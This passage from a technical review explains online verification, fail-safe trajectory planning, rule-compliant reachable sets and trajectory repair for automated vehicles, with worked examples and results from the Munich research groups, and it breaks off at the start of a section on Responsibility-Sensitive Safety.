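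Althoff and Dolan examined three versions of this scene. In the first, the second oncoming car was far enough away, and the verifier approved the lane change. In the second, that car started 25 metres closer. The verifier rejected the plan, so the ego vehicle had to follow its previous plan and stop behind the obstacle. In the third, the oncoming car left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The verifier then removed the assumption that this car would stay in its lane, and confirmed that the ego vehicle could stop before a possible impact.

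Verifying the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds, less time than driving it. The researchers estimated that a result would have to arrive within about 0.1 seconds if a child stepped into the road, so they planned to store verified evasive manoeuvres in a database for such cases.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to urban traffic, with intersections, cyclists and pedestrians, in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Their goal is legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle causes no accident as long as others behave lawfully. Other drivers can still cause collisions, for example by running into the back of a stationary car.

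### One planning cycle

The most detailed account of the method comes from Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Each planning cycle has five steps:

1. The planner delivers an intended trajectory. It usually covers several seconds, and the planner has optimized it for comfort, assuming that other road users do what is most likely.
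2. The verifier computes a set-based prediction of all the places that others could lawfully occupy.
3. It looks along the intended trajectory for the last moment at which the vehicle can still be certain of avoiding all these places. This moment is the time-to-react.
4. It plans a fail-safe trajectory that starts there and leads to a state in which the vehicle stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable area.
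5. It joins the first part of the intended trajectory to the fail-safe trajectory. The vehicle may drive this combination only if the verifier has established that both parts are safe. Otherwise, it continues with the last combination that passed.

The verifier does not require the whole intended trajectory to be safe, because the predicted sets grow so quickly that few long plans would avoid them. In the earlier motorway example, the set for the car in front was already 90 metres long after three seconds. But most of the possibilities in these sets never happen, and new measurements soon rule them out. By the time the vehicle nears the end of the first part, the verifier has usually approved a new intended trajectory in a later cycle, so the vehicle seldom drives the fail-safe part.

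The predictions must also be quick to compute. TUM's *The accident preventers*, a press release on the 2020 study, says the researchers use simplified models of other road users that can move more freely than real ones. The resulting over-approximations extend three to six seconds ahead.

Pek and Althoff attach the fail-safe trajectory at the latest possible point because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as it can. The experiments in the 2020 study use a simpler arrangement. The system verifies only the part of the intended trajectory that the vehicle will drive before the next cycle begins, about 0.6 seconds later, and attaches the fail-safe trajectory at the end of that part.

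### States from which the vehicle can stay safe

A plan can avoid collisions for its full length and still end too close to a stopped car for the ego vehicle to brake in time, as in the motorway example.

*Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) introduced invariably safe sets to exclude such endings. The invariably safe set at a given time contains every collision-free state from which the vehicle can remain collision-free at all later times, whatever other road users lawfully do. The time-to-react is the latest time at which the intended trajectory is still inside the invariably safe set for that time.

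Nobody can test every later time separately, so the researchers use two conditions that each guarantee safety. The first is the safe distance for braking, calculated with the same formula as in R_G1. The second is the evasive distance, at which the ego vehicle can still swerve into an adjacent lane:

d_eva = v_ego · t_eva − Δs_o, with t_eva = √(2w / a_lat) + t_steer

Here w is the sideways distance the vehicle must cover to enter the other lane completely, a_lat is its maximum sideways acceleration, and t_steer is the reaction time of the steering. The term Δs_o is the distance the vehicle ahead travels during the manoeuvre while braking as hard as it can.

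The following table shows the results of both formulas for an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). As in Pek and Althoff's driving experiments, the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², needs to move 3.5 metres sideways, and has reaction times of 0.3 seconds.

| Obstacle ahead | Safe distance (braking) | Evasive distance (swerving) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 32.6 m | 18.5 m |
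| Car at 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² | 10.1 m | 3.8 m |

Suppose a car has broken down 80 metres ahead, and the intended trajectory continues towards it at a constant 15 m/s. If the vehicle can only brake, the time-to-react is 3.2 seconds, at which point it is 32.6 metres from the obstacle. If the adjacent lane is free, the vehicle can wait until 4.1 seconds and then swerve. Swerving allows a later reaction at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to the speed. With these values, braking allows a later reaction than swerving at speeds below about 7.5 m/s.

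Every state that satisfies either condition belongs to S(t), but S(t) may contain other states, so the two conditions give an under-approximation of it. This error makes the verifier intervene too early but never too late. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of road users.

The time-to-react can also be bounded from above. A 2018 study in Koschi's dissertation computes the reachable set of the ego vehicle itself, starting from successive points on the intended trajectory. Once this set contains no collision-free states, no evasive manoeuvre exists. At one simulated intersection, reacting after 1.1 seconds would be too late, while an optimizer still found an escape at 1.0 seconds. The two bounds differed by at most 0.2 seconds in the three scenarios tested.

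### The induction proof

Each check covers only the next few seconds, but Pek and Althoff claim safety for unlimited time. They prove it by induction, showing that the vehicle is safe at the start and that if it is safe in one cycle, it is also safe in the next.

In the base case, the ego vehicle is standing still in a safe place, such as a parking space, and the planner delivers a first intended trajectory. If the verifier can approve the first part of this trajectory together with a fail-safe trajectory, the vehicle may set off on the combination. Otherwise, it remains at a standstill, which is its fail-safe trajectory.

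**Inductive step.** Assume that in cycle k the vehicle is driving a verified combination, and that the planner delivers a new intended trajectory. There are two possibilities:

- The verifier approves it. The vehicle switches to the new combination, which is collision-free against all lawful behaviour and ends in an invariably safe state.
- The verifier does not approve it. The vehicle continues with the combination from cycle k, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end if necessary. This combination was collision-free against all lawful behaviour when the verifier approved it, and it still is.

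Either way, the vehicle drives a verified combination in cycle k + 1. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

The proof depends mainly on the second possibility. An old plan remains valid because its prediction already covered everything other road users could lawfully do. If the car in front brakes hard half a second later, it is still inside the set the verifier computed for it.

The proof needs several premises, some of which the researchers state as requirements on the rest of the vehicle:

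- **A safe start.** The first cycle begins in a state where the vehicle can remain.
- **A correct picture of the surroundings.** The sensors detect every relevant road user in view, and the measured positions and speeds are accurate within known bounds. The map shows the lanes, the pedestrian crossings and the areas where stopping is forbidden.
- **Lawful behaviour.** The predicted sets contain all lawful movements of the others, and the others do behave lawfully. If someone breaks a rule, the verifier widens its prediction for that road user and looks for a new fail-safe trajectory, but the proof no longer guarantees that one exists.
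- **A smooth connection in time.** Each new trajectory starts from a state that the vehicle will actually reach on its current one, and the verifier finishes before the vehicle gets there.
- **Accurate driving.** The vehicle follows the verified trajectory. To allow for deviations, one can enlarge the obstacles or compute the ego vehicle's own reachable set along the plan. The proof in the 2020 study covers discrete time steps and refers to separate work for the motion between them and for control errors.
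- **A lasting safe end.** The vehicle can stay in its final state without causing an accident.
- **An available fallback.** The vehicle can still retrieve the last fail-safe trajectory if its computer fails. Pek and colleagues propose storing it in redundant memory.

Under the premise about the final state, a car cannot stop just anywhere. Mobile robotics often uses a weaker standard, passive safety, which requires only that the robot is at rest when a collision happens. Koschi objects that a car could meet this standard by stopping so abruptly, or in such a place, that others cannot avoid it. In the 2020 study, a fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in a designated area, such as the rightmost lane well away from an intersection.

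### Splitting the motion into two convex problems

The verifier has to find a fail-safe trajectory many times a second. This is generally a hard optimization problem because steering and speed affect each other and the vehicle may pass an obstacle on either side. A solver can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, or fail to find a usable one in time.

Convex problems do not have this difficulty. The solutions their constraints allow form a region without holes or dents, and any solution better than all its neighbours is the best overall. Pek and Althoff obtain two such problems by describing the motion with one coordinate along the lane and one across it.

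The first problem determines the motion along the lane. Its unknowns are position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The predicted sets become a limit on position at each instant, such as "no further than 40 metres after two seconds". The cost function penalizes acceleration and jerk, so even an emergency plan is as comfortable as the situation allows.

The plan must also keep a safe or evasive distance at its end. The formula for the safe distance includes the square of the speed, which the solver cannot handle directly. The researchers replace the resulting curve with straight segments that never require less distance than the curve does. More segments match the curve more closely but take longer to compute.

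The second problem determines the sideways motion, using the speed that the first problem has already fixed for every instant. Because the speed is known and the vehicle is assumed to point almost along the lane, the equations are linear. Three circles represent the vehicle's body, and each must stay between a left and a right limit.

Braking and swerving still share the tyres' grip, so before planning, the program checks whether braking alone would prevent a collision. If so, it plans the braking manoeuvre. If not, it calculates how much sideways acceleration a swerve requires and leaves only the remaining grip for braking. For example, if the vehicle has 1.5 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, with a steering delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs a sideways acceleration of 2 · 3.5 / 1.2², or about 4.9 m/s². If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, √(8² − 4.9²), or about 6.3 m/s², remains for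 braking.

Because the program splits the problem and fixes the speed first, it may miss a workable combination of braking and steering in a complicated situation. The vehicle then falls back on its previous verified plan, so it stays safe but loses a possible way to continue. The 2020 study reduces this problem by first computing the area the ego vehicle can reach. It then extracts driving corridors from this area, each of which determines, for example, whether the vehicle passes an obstacle on the left or the right. If the solver finds no trajectory in the most spacious corridor, it tries the next.

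### The BMW experiments

Pek and Althoff installed the verifier in a BMW 7 Series and conducted 127 driving experiments. They describe three of the scenarios in detail.

| Situation | Response | Time-to-react | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foam car stands in the lane, and a malicious planner ignores it | Brakes to a standstill directly in front of it | 7 s | 13 ms |
| A simulated car cuts in and makes an emergency stop | Swerves onto the hard shoulder | 3.25 s | 26 ms |
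| A pedestrian steps into the lane (a foam figure with simulated movement) | Swerves into the left lane, then stops | 6.5 s | 23 ms |

The researchers built the malicious planner to be as unhelpful as possible. It aimed for random speeds and made the vehicle sway from side to side with random frequency and amplitude, although the vehicle could physically follow all its trajectories. In the experiment with the foam car, it accelerated the vehicle to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle. The verifier let the vehicle follow this plan until the time-to-react and then executed the fail-safe trajectory.

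In the cut-in experiment, the vehicle could wait one time step (0.25 seconds) longer to swerve than to brake. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.1 m/s². The highest value in any experiment was 4.8 m/s², during the swerve around the pedestrian.

The vehicle remained safe in all 127 experiments. This is weak statistical evidence of safety, given the hundreds of millions of kilometres mentioned above. The vehicle never exceeded 15 m/s, and the researchers had arranged the critical situations themselves. But the drives support two premises of the proof. The verifier finished quickly enough for a planner that delivers a plan every 50 milliseconds, and a real car could follow the emergency plans even though they came from a simplified model.

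The 4.2 seconds reported in 2014 and the later 26 milliseconds measure different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Althoff and Dolan needed the 4.2 seconds to compute the ego vehicle's reachable set, which accounts for sensor noise and imperfect steering. Pek and Althoff mention this computation only as a possible addition. They also ran their verifier on recordings of commuter traffic to see how often it would intervene.

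### A planner that ignores all other traffic

Pek and colleagues took the idea of an unreliable planner further in 2020. They recorded urban traffic with a BMW 7 Series and afterwards tested their method on the recordings, so the verifier did not control a real car. Each verification took 177 milliseconds on average. They combined the verifier with three planners:

- The first optimizes its trajectory against the most likely behaviour of others.
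- The second is the same planner, except that it ignores all other road users. It stands in for a learned planner that has not yet learned to avoid collisions.
- The third chooses from a finite set of sampled trajectories, also using the most likely behaviour.

In one scenario, the ego vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the verifier could not rule out that the vehicle would have to stop in the middle of the intersection, in the path of an oncoming car, to let a cyclist pass. The fail-safe trajectories therefore stopped it before the intersection. As soon as the cyclist had passed, the verifier approved the turn, and the vehicle completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.

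All three planners needed this intervention. The planner that ignored traffic accelerated more aggressively, so the vehicle had to brake harder, at up to 6 m/s². The vehicle stood at the intersection for less than two seconds.

In another scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone walks into the road. With the first and third planners, the fail-safe trajectory slowed the vehicle until the planner itself reacted. The second planner never reacted, so the vehicle alternated between intended and fail-safe trajectories. The vehicle still avoided the pedestrian, and its average speed was 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s with the first planner.

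Crossing the road in front of traffic is illegal for pedestrians, so this second result depended on the researchers relaxing the rules in the prediction for this man, which they did because he seemed inattentive. They suggest that operators could do the same for all children near a school.

A third scenario shows that a fallback need not begin with braking. The ego vehicle attempts to change lanes in front of a car approaching from behind, which might accelerate. Its first fail-safe trajectory returns to the original lane. One or two cycles later, the verifier establishes that the gap is large enough, and the vehicle completes the lane change without using a fallback.

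### Why the origin of the plan does not matter

We would expect these results from the structure of the proof. The verifier treats an intended trajectory as a series of positions and speeds and checks whether they avoid the predicted sets. The proof uses the result of this check but no property of the planner, so it is equally valid whether the trajectory came from an optimizer, a neural network or a random number generator. Similarly, a proof assistant can check a proof without information about its author.

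For the proof to apply, the trajectory must begin where the current plan allows the vehicle to switch, and the vehicle must be physically able to follow it. The malicious planner met both formal requirements. A learned planner might not, in which case another component has to reject or correct its output first.

Certifying every plan appeals to developers because they can change the planner without repeating the safety argument. Pek and colleagues argue that only the safety layer needs certification. They say their prototype modules contain a few thousand lines of code, few enough for software tools to check against a specification. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) reports that the approach also kept vehicles safe when machine learning produced the intended trajectories. The fail-safe trajectories come from conventional optimization.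 Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for them because fail-safe planning has to meet strict time limits and be open to audit.

The quality of the planner still affects how the vehicle drives. A planner whose trajectories always fail the check would leave the vehicle parked forever, and this would count as a success under the base case of the proof. A planner that often fails would put passengers through repeated emergency braking.

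The proof also covers only legal safety. In the 2020 study, an intended trajectory passes if it avoids the predicted sets and connects to a fail-safe trajectory, which must respect the speed limit. A plan to drive through a red light at an empty intersection could meet both conditions. The verifier would also have to check the ego vehicle's own duties to exclude such a plan, and the vehicle would need a way to replace a plan that violates them with one that doesn't.

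## Finding and repairing plans so that they satisfy the rules

A collision check removes from the ego vehicle's reachable set every state in which the vehicle would touch an obstacle or leave the road. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have extended this method to traffic rules by also removing states that would break a formula such as R_G1. A planner then searches only the remaining states. If a finished plan breaks a rule, trajectory repair replaces the part that causes the violation.

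### Splitting the reachable set

A collision happens at one instant, but many traffic rules depend on what the vehicle does at several instants. For example, the ego vehicle may cross a stop line only if it has stood still beforehand. The program therefore has to record, for each part of the reachable set, how much of the rule the vehicle has already fulfilled.

Irani Liu and Althoff (2023), in *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, do this in four steps:

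1. They compute the ego vehicle's reachable set one time step after another, treating the vehicle as a point with limited speed and acceleration along and across the road.
2. They split each set along the boundaries of the predicates. Within one piece, every predicate has the same truth value everywhere, for example "in the left-hand lane" and "behind the lorry". A graph records which pieces the vehicle can reach from which others.
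3. They translate the rule into an automaton. This is a small abstract machine that reads the true predicates at each time step and changes its state accordingly. It accepts a sequence that ends in one of its accepting states, and it gets stuck if the sequence breaks the rule.
4. They combine the graph with the automaton and keep only the paths that both allow. Each such path is a driving corridor, a sequence of limits on position and speed that a planner can use as constraints.

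Irani Liu and Althoff's earlier version, in *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, handled only conditions tied to fixed time intervals. The 2023 version accepts formulas in metric temporal logic.

The fourth step saves a great deal of work because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the plan, while the effort for the combined search grows only in proportion to the number of pieces in the graph. In one scene with three lanes and six other vehicles, the graph used by Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll contains about 250 billion paths, and their method checks each one separately.

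In *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, Lercher and Althoff (2024) run the automaton while computing the reachable sets. They label each piece of a set with the automaton states it can correspond to and drop the piece as soon as the automaton has no valid transition. They also split a set only along predicates that can still affect the result. If the rule is "the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane at some point", the lane no longer matters once the vehicle has been there.

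In a scene where the ego vehicle has to give way, the 2023 method first explores the intersection and then rejects every path that enters it. The newer method does not explore the intersection at all, and it needed 23 pieces instead of 163 and 12 milliseconds instead of 185. Lercher and Althoff also tested the newer method on 125 scenes from exiD, recordings of German motorway ramps, using the rule on joining vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues could not test on highD. For a horizon of 2.4 seconds, three quarters of the computations finished within 70 milliseconds, and the slowest took 332.

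### A lane change in three time steps

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left-hand lane of a motorway at 30 m/s and must be in the right-hand lane three seconds from now to take an exit. A 16-metre lorry in the right-hand lane travels at a constant 20 m/s, and its rear bumper is 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The ego vehicle can brake at up to 4 m/s² and does not accelerate. There is no other traffic.

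The example tracks only position and speed along the road and treats the lane change as instantaneous. Kochdumper and Bak (2023) use the same simplification in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* to choose between manoeuvres quickly.

R_G1 suspends the distance requirement for three seconds only when another vehicle cuts in, so when the ego vehicle changes lanes itself, it must keep a safe distance from the lorry as soon as they share a lane. With the braking limits and reaction time from the motorway study, that distance is 0.3·v + v²/20 − 19.05 metres, where v is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s.

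| Time | Lorry's rear bumper | Ego vehicle's front bumper | Ego vehicle's speed | Safe distance at the lowest speed | Part of the right-hand lane that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 45 m | 28 to 30 m | 26 to 30 m/s | 22.6 m | none |
| 2 s | 65 m | 52 to 60 m | 22 to 30 m/s | 11.8 m | 52 to 53.2 m |
| 3 s | 85 m | 72 to 90 m | 18 to 30 m/s | 2.6 m | 72 to 82.4 m |

After one second, even an ego vehicle that has braked as hard as possible is only 17 metres behind the lorry, but it would need to be 22.6 metres behind. The program therefore removes the right-hand lane at that step. R_G1 has no effect in the left-hand lane, and the program keeps every position there.

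The automaton for this task needs two states, "in the left-hand lane" and "in the right-hand lane", and only the second is accepting. It has no available transition when R_G1 is violated. The program deletes any path that is still in the left-hand lane after three seconds, because that path does not end in the accepting state. Two corridors remain, one in which the ego vehicle changes lanes between the first and second time steps and one in which it does so between the second and third.

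Not every plan in these corridors obeys the rule. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and changes lanes in the last second. It ends at 76.5 metres, inside the remaining part of the lane, but at its final speed of 21 m/s it needs a gap of 9.3 metres to the lorry and has only 8.5. This plan stayed in the corridor because the table used the safe distance for 18 m/s, the lowest speed in the range. If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it ends 13 metres behind the lorry at 18 m/s and complies.

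### What an empty set proves

If the lorry started only 14 metres ahead, full braking would leave gaps of 6, 2 and 2 metres at the three time steps, but R_G1 would require 22.6, 11.8 and 2.6 metres. The right-hand lane would be empty throughout. The ego vehicle could not pass the lorry in time either, so no plan within these limits would both take the exit and obey the rule. A collision check alone would miss this, because the vehicles would still be 2 metres apart.

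Lercher and Althoff prove the general result behind this conclusion, which is that their computed set contains every trajectory that the modelled vehicle can drive and that satisfies the formula. The proof is by induction over time steps. If the set contains a compliant trajectory's state at one step, it still contains that trajectory's next state after the algorithm moves the set forward, splits it and merges the pieces. An empty set therefore proves that no compliant plan exists in the model, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that one does, because the over-approximation may have added all the remaining states. A planner still has to find a concrete trajectory and check it against the rule.

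An empty result is useful because the vehicle can reject a demand before it starts planning. In one of Irani Liu and Althoff's scenes, the program found immediately that the vehicle could not reach a certain lanelet within five time steps. The vehicle can then drop a less important demand or fall back on a fail-safe trajectory.

Whether a program should underestimate or overestimate the size of obstacles depends on what it has to prove. To show that no plan exists, it must not exclude any space that might be free. Irani Liu and Althoff therefore make the obstacles slightly too small and replace the ego vehicle's body with a circle that fits inside it. A trajectory found this way could still clip another car, so it needs a separate collision check. A verifier that approves plans has to make the obstacles too large, so that its errors lead it to reject safe plans rather than approve unsafe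 ones.

In *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kochdumper and Bak (2023) check whether every behaviour of a system satisfies a formula, rather than whether one satisfying behaviour exists. Here, an over-approximation can cause false alarms, so their program refines the computation until it proves the formula or finds a real violation.

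Both Munich studies used one predicted trajectory for each of the other vehicles, so an empty set shows only that no compliant plan exists if those vehicles drive as predicted. Lercher and Althoff consider single predictions adequate for guiding a planner but recommend set-based predictions for fail-safe trajectories.

The other condition concerns the past. When Irani Liu and Althoff rewrite formulas for their automata, they treat every remaining reference to a time before the plan begins as false. Taken literally, this means a car that started to cut in one second before the plan begins would not suspend R_G1. The program could then report that no compliant plan exists even though the original rule would allow one.

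### Searching inside the corridors

Irani Liu and Althoff measured how much the corridors help a planner that generates many candidate trajectories and picks one. In their motorway scene, another vehicle joins from a ramp ahead of the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle may not move into the right-hand lane behind it. Of 3,839 drivable candidates, 58% obeyed this rule. When they also required the ego vehicle to reach a certain lanelet between the 5th and 12th time steps, only 18 candidates (about 0.5%) complied.

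The researchers then drew the candidates from the corridor, and the share rose to 25%. When they also discarded every candidate that left the corridor at any step, the remaining 62 all complied. The planner was faster without the corridors in the easier versions of the scene, but in the hardest version its search took almost a hundred times longer than before.

Computing the corridors takes less time when the vehicle has less room to maneuver, because there are fewer pieces to process. In a crowded scene with cars and cyclists, the computing time fell from 140 to 4 milliseconds when the researchers raised the ego vehicle's initial speed from 4.7 m/s to 14.6 m/s, where a collision was unavoidable.

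The method cannot handle rules about orientation or jerk because its vehicle model does not include them. Irani Liu and Althoff pass such cases on to trajectory repair.

### Repairing a plan

Trajectory repair works with any planner, because it uses only the planner's output. Lin and colleagues argue that changing part of a plan takes less computing time than starting again, and that frequent replanning can make a vehicle's behaviour confusing to others. In each planning cycle, their program does the following:

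1. A monitor looks for the first time step at which the plan breaks a rule. They call this the time-to-violation.
2. A satisfiability solver, which searches for truth values that make a logical formula true, selects a way to satisfy the rule. The researchers have previously broken each rule down into simpler statements joined by "and" and "or".
3. The program looks for the time-to-comply, the last time step from which the vehicle can still put the solver's choice into practice. Considering every possible manoeuvre would take too long, so it tries only a few, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering.
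4. Starting from that state, it computes rule-compliant reachable sets with Lercher and Althoff's method and optimizes a smooth trajectory inside them.
5. The monitor checks the result. If the attempt fails, the solver rules out this choice and proposes another.

In one recorded scene, a vehicle crosses a stop line after three seconds without having stopped. The solver's first proposal concerns the position of the line at the previous time step, which no manoeuvre can change. Its second is to keep the line in front of the vehicle throughout the plan. This requires the vehicle to start braking no later than 2.4 seconds into the plan, so the program keeps the first 2.4 seconds of the original plan and replaces the rest.

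The repaired plan satisfies the stop-line rule because it ends before the vehicle has crossed the line. The plan does not contain the full three-second wait. The vehicle still waits because, until it has stood still for that long, every new plan to cross the line breaks the rule and the program repairs it again.

For R_G1, the solver can choose from four statements:

- The ego vehicle always keeps a safe distance.
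- It is never behind the other vehicle.
- It is never in the same lane as the other vehicle.
- The other vehicle has always cut in within the last three seconds.

Each statement has to hold for the whole plan, which is stricter than the rule. In the lorry example, the ego vehicle starts too close to the lorry but in a different lane, and later is in the same lane at a safe distance. This satisfies R_G1 at every time step, although none of the four statements is true throughout. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping the requirement between the time-to-comply and the time-to-violation. They argue that such changes in which statements are true are rare in short plans. A failed repair still does not prove that no compliant plan exists.

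### Which statement to change first

The solver starts with the statements whose truth values seem easiest to change, so it needs a measure of how close each one is to changing. Ordinary robustness can be a misleading measure. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) object in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* that developers usually define it without considering how the vehicle moves.

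Suppose two cars are each half a metre from the edge of their lane. One is driving parallel to the edge, and the other is drifting towards it at 1 m/s. If robustness is the distance to the edge, both cars have a robustness of 0.5, although the second will leave the lane in half a second unless it steers back. For complicated predicates such as cut_in, there is no obvious distance to measure, so developers have to tune a formula by hand.

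Model predictive robustness measures how likely a predicate is to keep its present truth value over the next h time steps:

P = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_h) / (h + 1)

Here p_i is the probability that the predicate will have the same truth value in i steps as it has now, so p₀ = 1. The researchers then rescale P using P_min and P_max, the lowest and highest values that occur for that predicate, which they determine separately for true and false cases. The predicate's robustness is (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) if it is true and the negative of this fraction if it is false.

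For example, if "in the same lane" is true now and stays true with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 at the next two steps, P is 0.8. With limits of 0.4 and 1, the robustness is about 0.67. Every predicate gets a value between −1 and 1, so the solver can compare a speed rule with a distance rule even though their units differ.

The researchers estimate the probabilities by generating random trajectories for the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and counting how often the predicate keeps its value. In the repair study, this took 1,500 samples over 1.56 seconds. The end points of the trajectories are drawn evenly from fixed ranges, so P is the share of sampled manoeuvres that preserve the truth value and does not predict what the planner will do.

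Sampling is too slow to use on the road, so the researchers train a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns a smooth function from examples, to predict the robustness from the current scene. While driving, the program still evaluates the predicate exactly. If the predicted robustness has the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero. A poor prediction can therefore make the solver try statements in an unhelpful order, but it cannot make a violation count as compliance.

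The benefit for repair was modest. On R_G1, the average number of attempts fell from 1.13 to 1.08 and the average computing time from 157 to 127 milliseconds.

Ordinary robustness is also a problem when a vehicle replans continually, because it depends on what has already happened (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025, *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*). If the ego vehicle has exceeded the speed limit by 3 km/h, the robustness of "always obey the limit" can never rise above −3. A continuation that exceeds the limit by 2 km/h then scores the same as one that obeys it. Ilyes and colleagues propose robustness-to-go, which evaluates only the remaining trajectory against the part of the formula that is still open. In their simulations, a controller performed better with this measure than with ordinary robustness.

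### Repair compared with replanning

Lin and colleagues tested trajectory repair on 150 scenes of up to four seconds from highD and from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. In each scene, a recorded vehicle broke a motorway or intersection rule. They made this vehicle the ego vehicle and treated its recorded path as the plan to repair. For comparison, they replanned the whole trajectory with two other methods, one that solves an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables and one that samples candidate trajectories.

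| | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | | | |
| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Replanning by optimization | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Replanning by sampling | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |
| **Computing time in one example scene** | | | |
| Repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Replanning by optimization | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
| Replanning by sampling | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |

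Over all 150 scenes, a repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds. On the motorway rules, repair was much faster than replanning but hardly more successful.

The larger differences in success at intersections partly reflect which methods Lin and colleagues chose for comparison. The optimization method handles only simple convex shapes, so the researchers had to enlarge the area where two paths cross, which often left no room for a solution. In the priority example, the sampling method found a compliant candidate only after the researchers increased the number of candidates from 270 to 5,508.

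Repair failed in a quarter of the priority scenes. In some, the recorded vehicle was already in a situation where no plan could comply. In others, the cause was the stricter version of the rule or an over-approximation that was too loose to guide the optimizer. The published success rates do not separate these causes.

Changing the plan as late as possible did not always save time. For the priority rule, repairs took 181 milliseconds on average, compared with 117 when the program replaced the plan from its first time step. The reachable sets had a larger effect on repair time. With a random search in their place, repairs for the stop-line rule took 492 milliseconds instead of 91, and repairs for the priority rule did not finish within one second.

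The researchers also connected the program to CARLA, a driving simulator with a detailed vehicle model. The planner used there combines Kochdumper and Bak's decision module with a trajectory optimizer and considers only a few rules, such as speed limits and traffic lights. With the repaired plans, the simulated vehicle waited at a stop line and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. These plans relied on a forecast that every other vehicle would keep its current acceleration.

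The final test used EDGAR, a Volkswagen Multivan that the Technical University of Munich has equipped for automated driving. Its planner did not use formalized traffic rules, and the vehicle would have crossed a stop line marked on a driveway. The repair program stopped the vehicle just before the line. The vehicle waited there for about five seconds instead of the required three because sensor processing used so much computing power that planning and repair slowed down.

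## The case for a short list of duties or a ranking of rules

Verification and repair work best when developers have formalized every relevant rule and the vehicle can obey all of them at once. But formalizing a traffic code is laborious, so some rules may be missing, and the rules may conflict. For example, if a van has stopped in a narrow lane, the ego vehicle may have to choose between crossing a solid line and not moving. Mehdipour and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how and to what extent automated vehicles should follow such rules.

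Some researchers therefore propose requiring less than full compliance with the traffic code. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the code with a few duties of care. Rulebooks can contain any number of rules but rank them by importance, so that a planner that can't satisfy them all violates the least important first.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to make one legal idea exact. This is the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if one of its neighbours swerves into it, so their goal, which is close to legal safety, is a car that never causes a collision. RSS pursues this goal through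 five duties:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way, since others have to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

The first duty leads to a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a_acc · ρ² + (v_r + a_acc · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

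If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the response time. During this time the rear car may accelerate by up to a_acc, and afterwards it must brake by at least b_min. The front car is assumed to brake by at most b_max.

The distance formula in R_G1 has the same structure, but it assumes that the rear car holds its speed until it starts to brake, while RSS allows for a rear car that is still accelerating. The following table compares the two formulas when both cars travel at 30 m/s. The front car brakes at up to 10.5 m/s², as in the German motorway study, and a_acc is set to 3 m/s² for illustration.

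| Response time | Braking of the rear car | Formula in R_G1 | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 11 m | 14 m |
| 1 s | 10 m/s² | 32 m | 43 m |
| 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 56 m | 62 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 77 m | 98 m |

With the values in the first row, a gap of 12 metres satisfies R_G1. But if the rear car is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the front car brakes, the two cars will collide. An online verifier doesn't need the extra margin because it checks the plan the vehicle is about to drive, including any acceleration. RSS has to allow for whatever the rear car might do during the response time.

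The choice of braking value has a larger effect than the choice of formula. The motorway study used the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration, whereas b_min is the least that a responsible driver must achieve, so a regulator could reasonably set it much lower. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, but if b_max is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the 14 metres in the first row become 57. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which they accept may differ between robots and humans and between dry and icy roads.

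### The proper response and the proof

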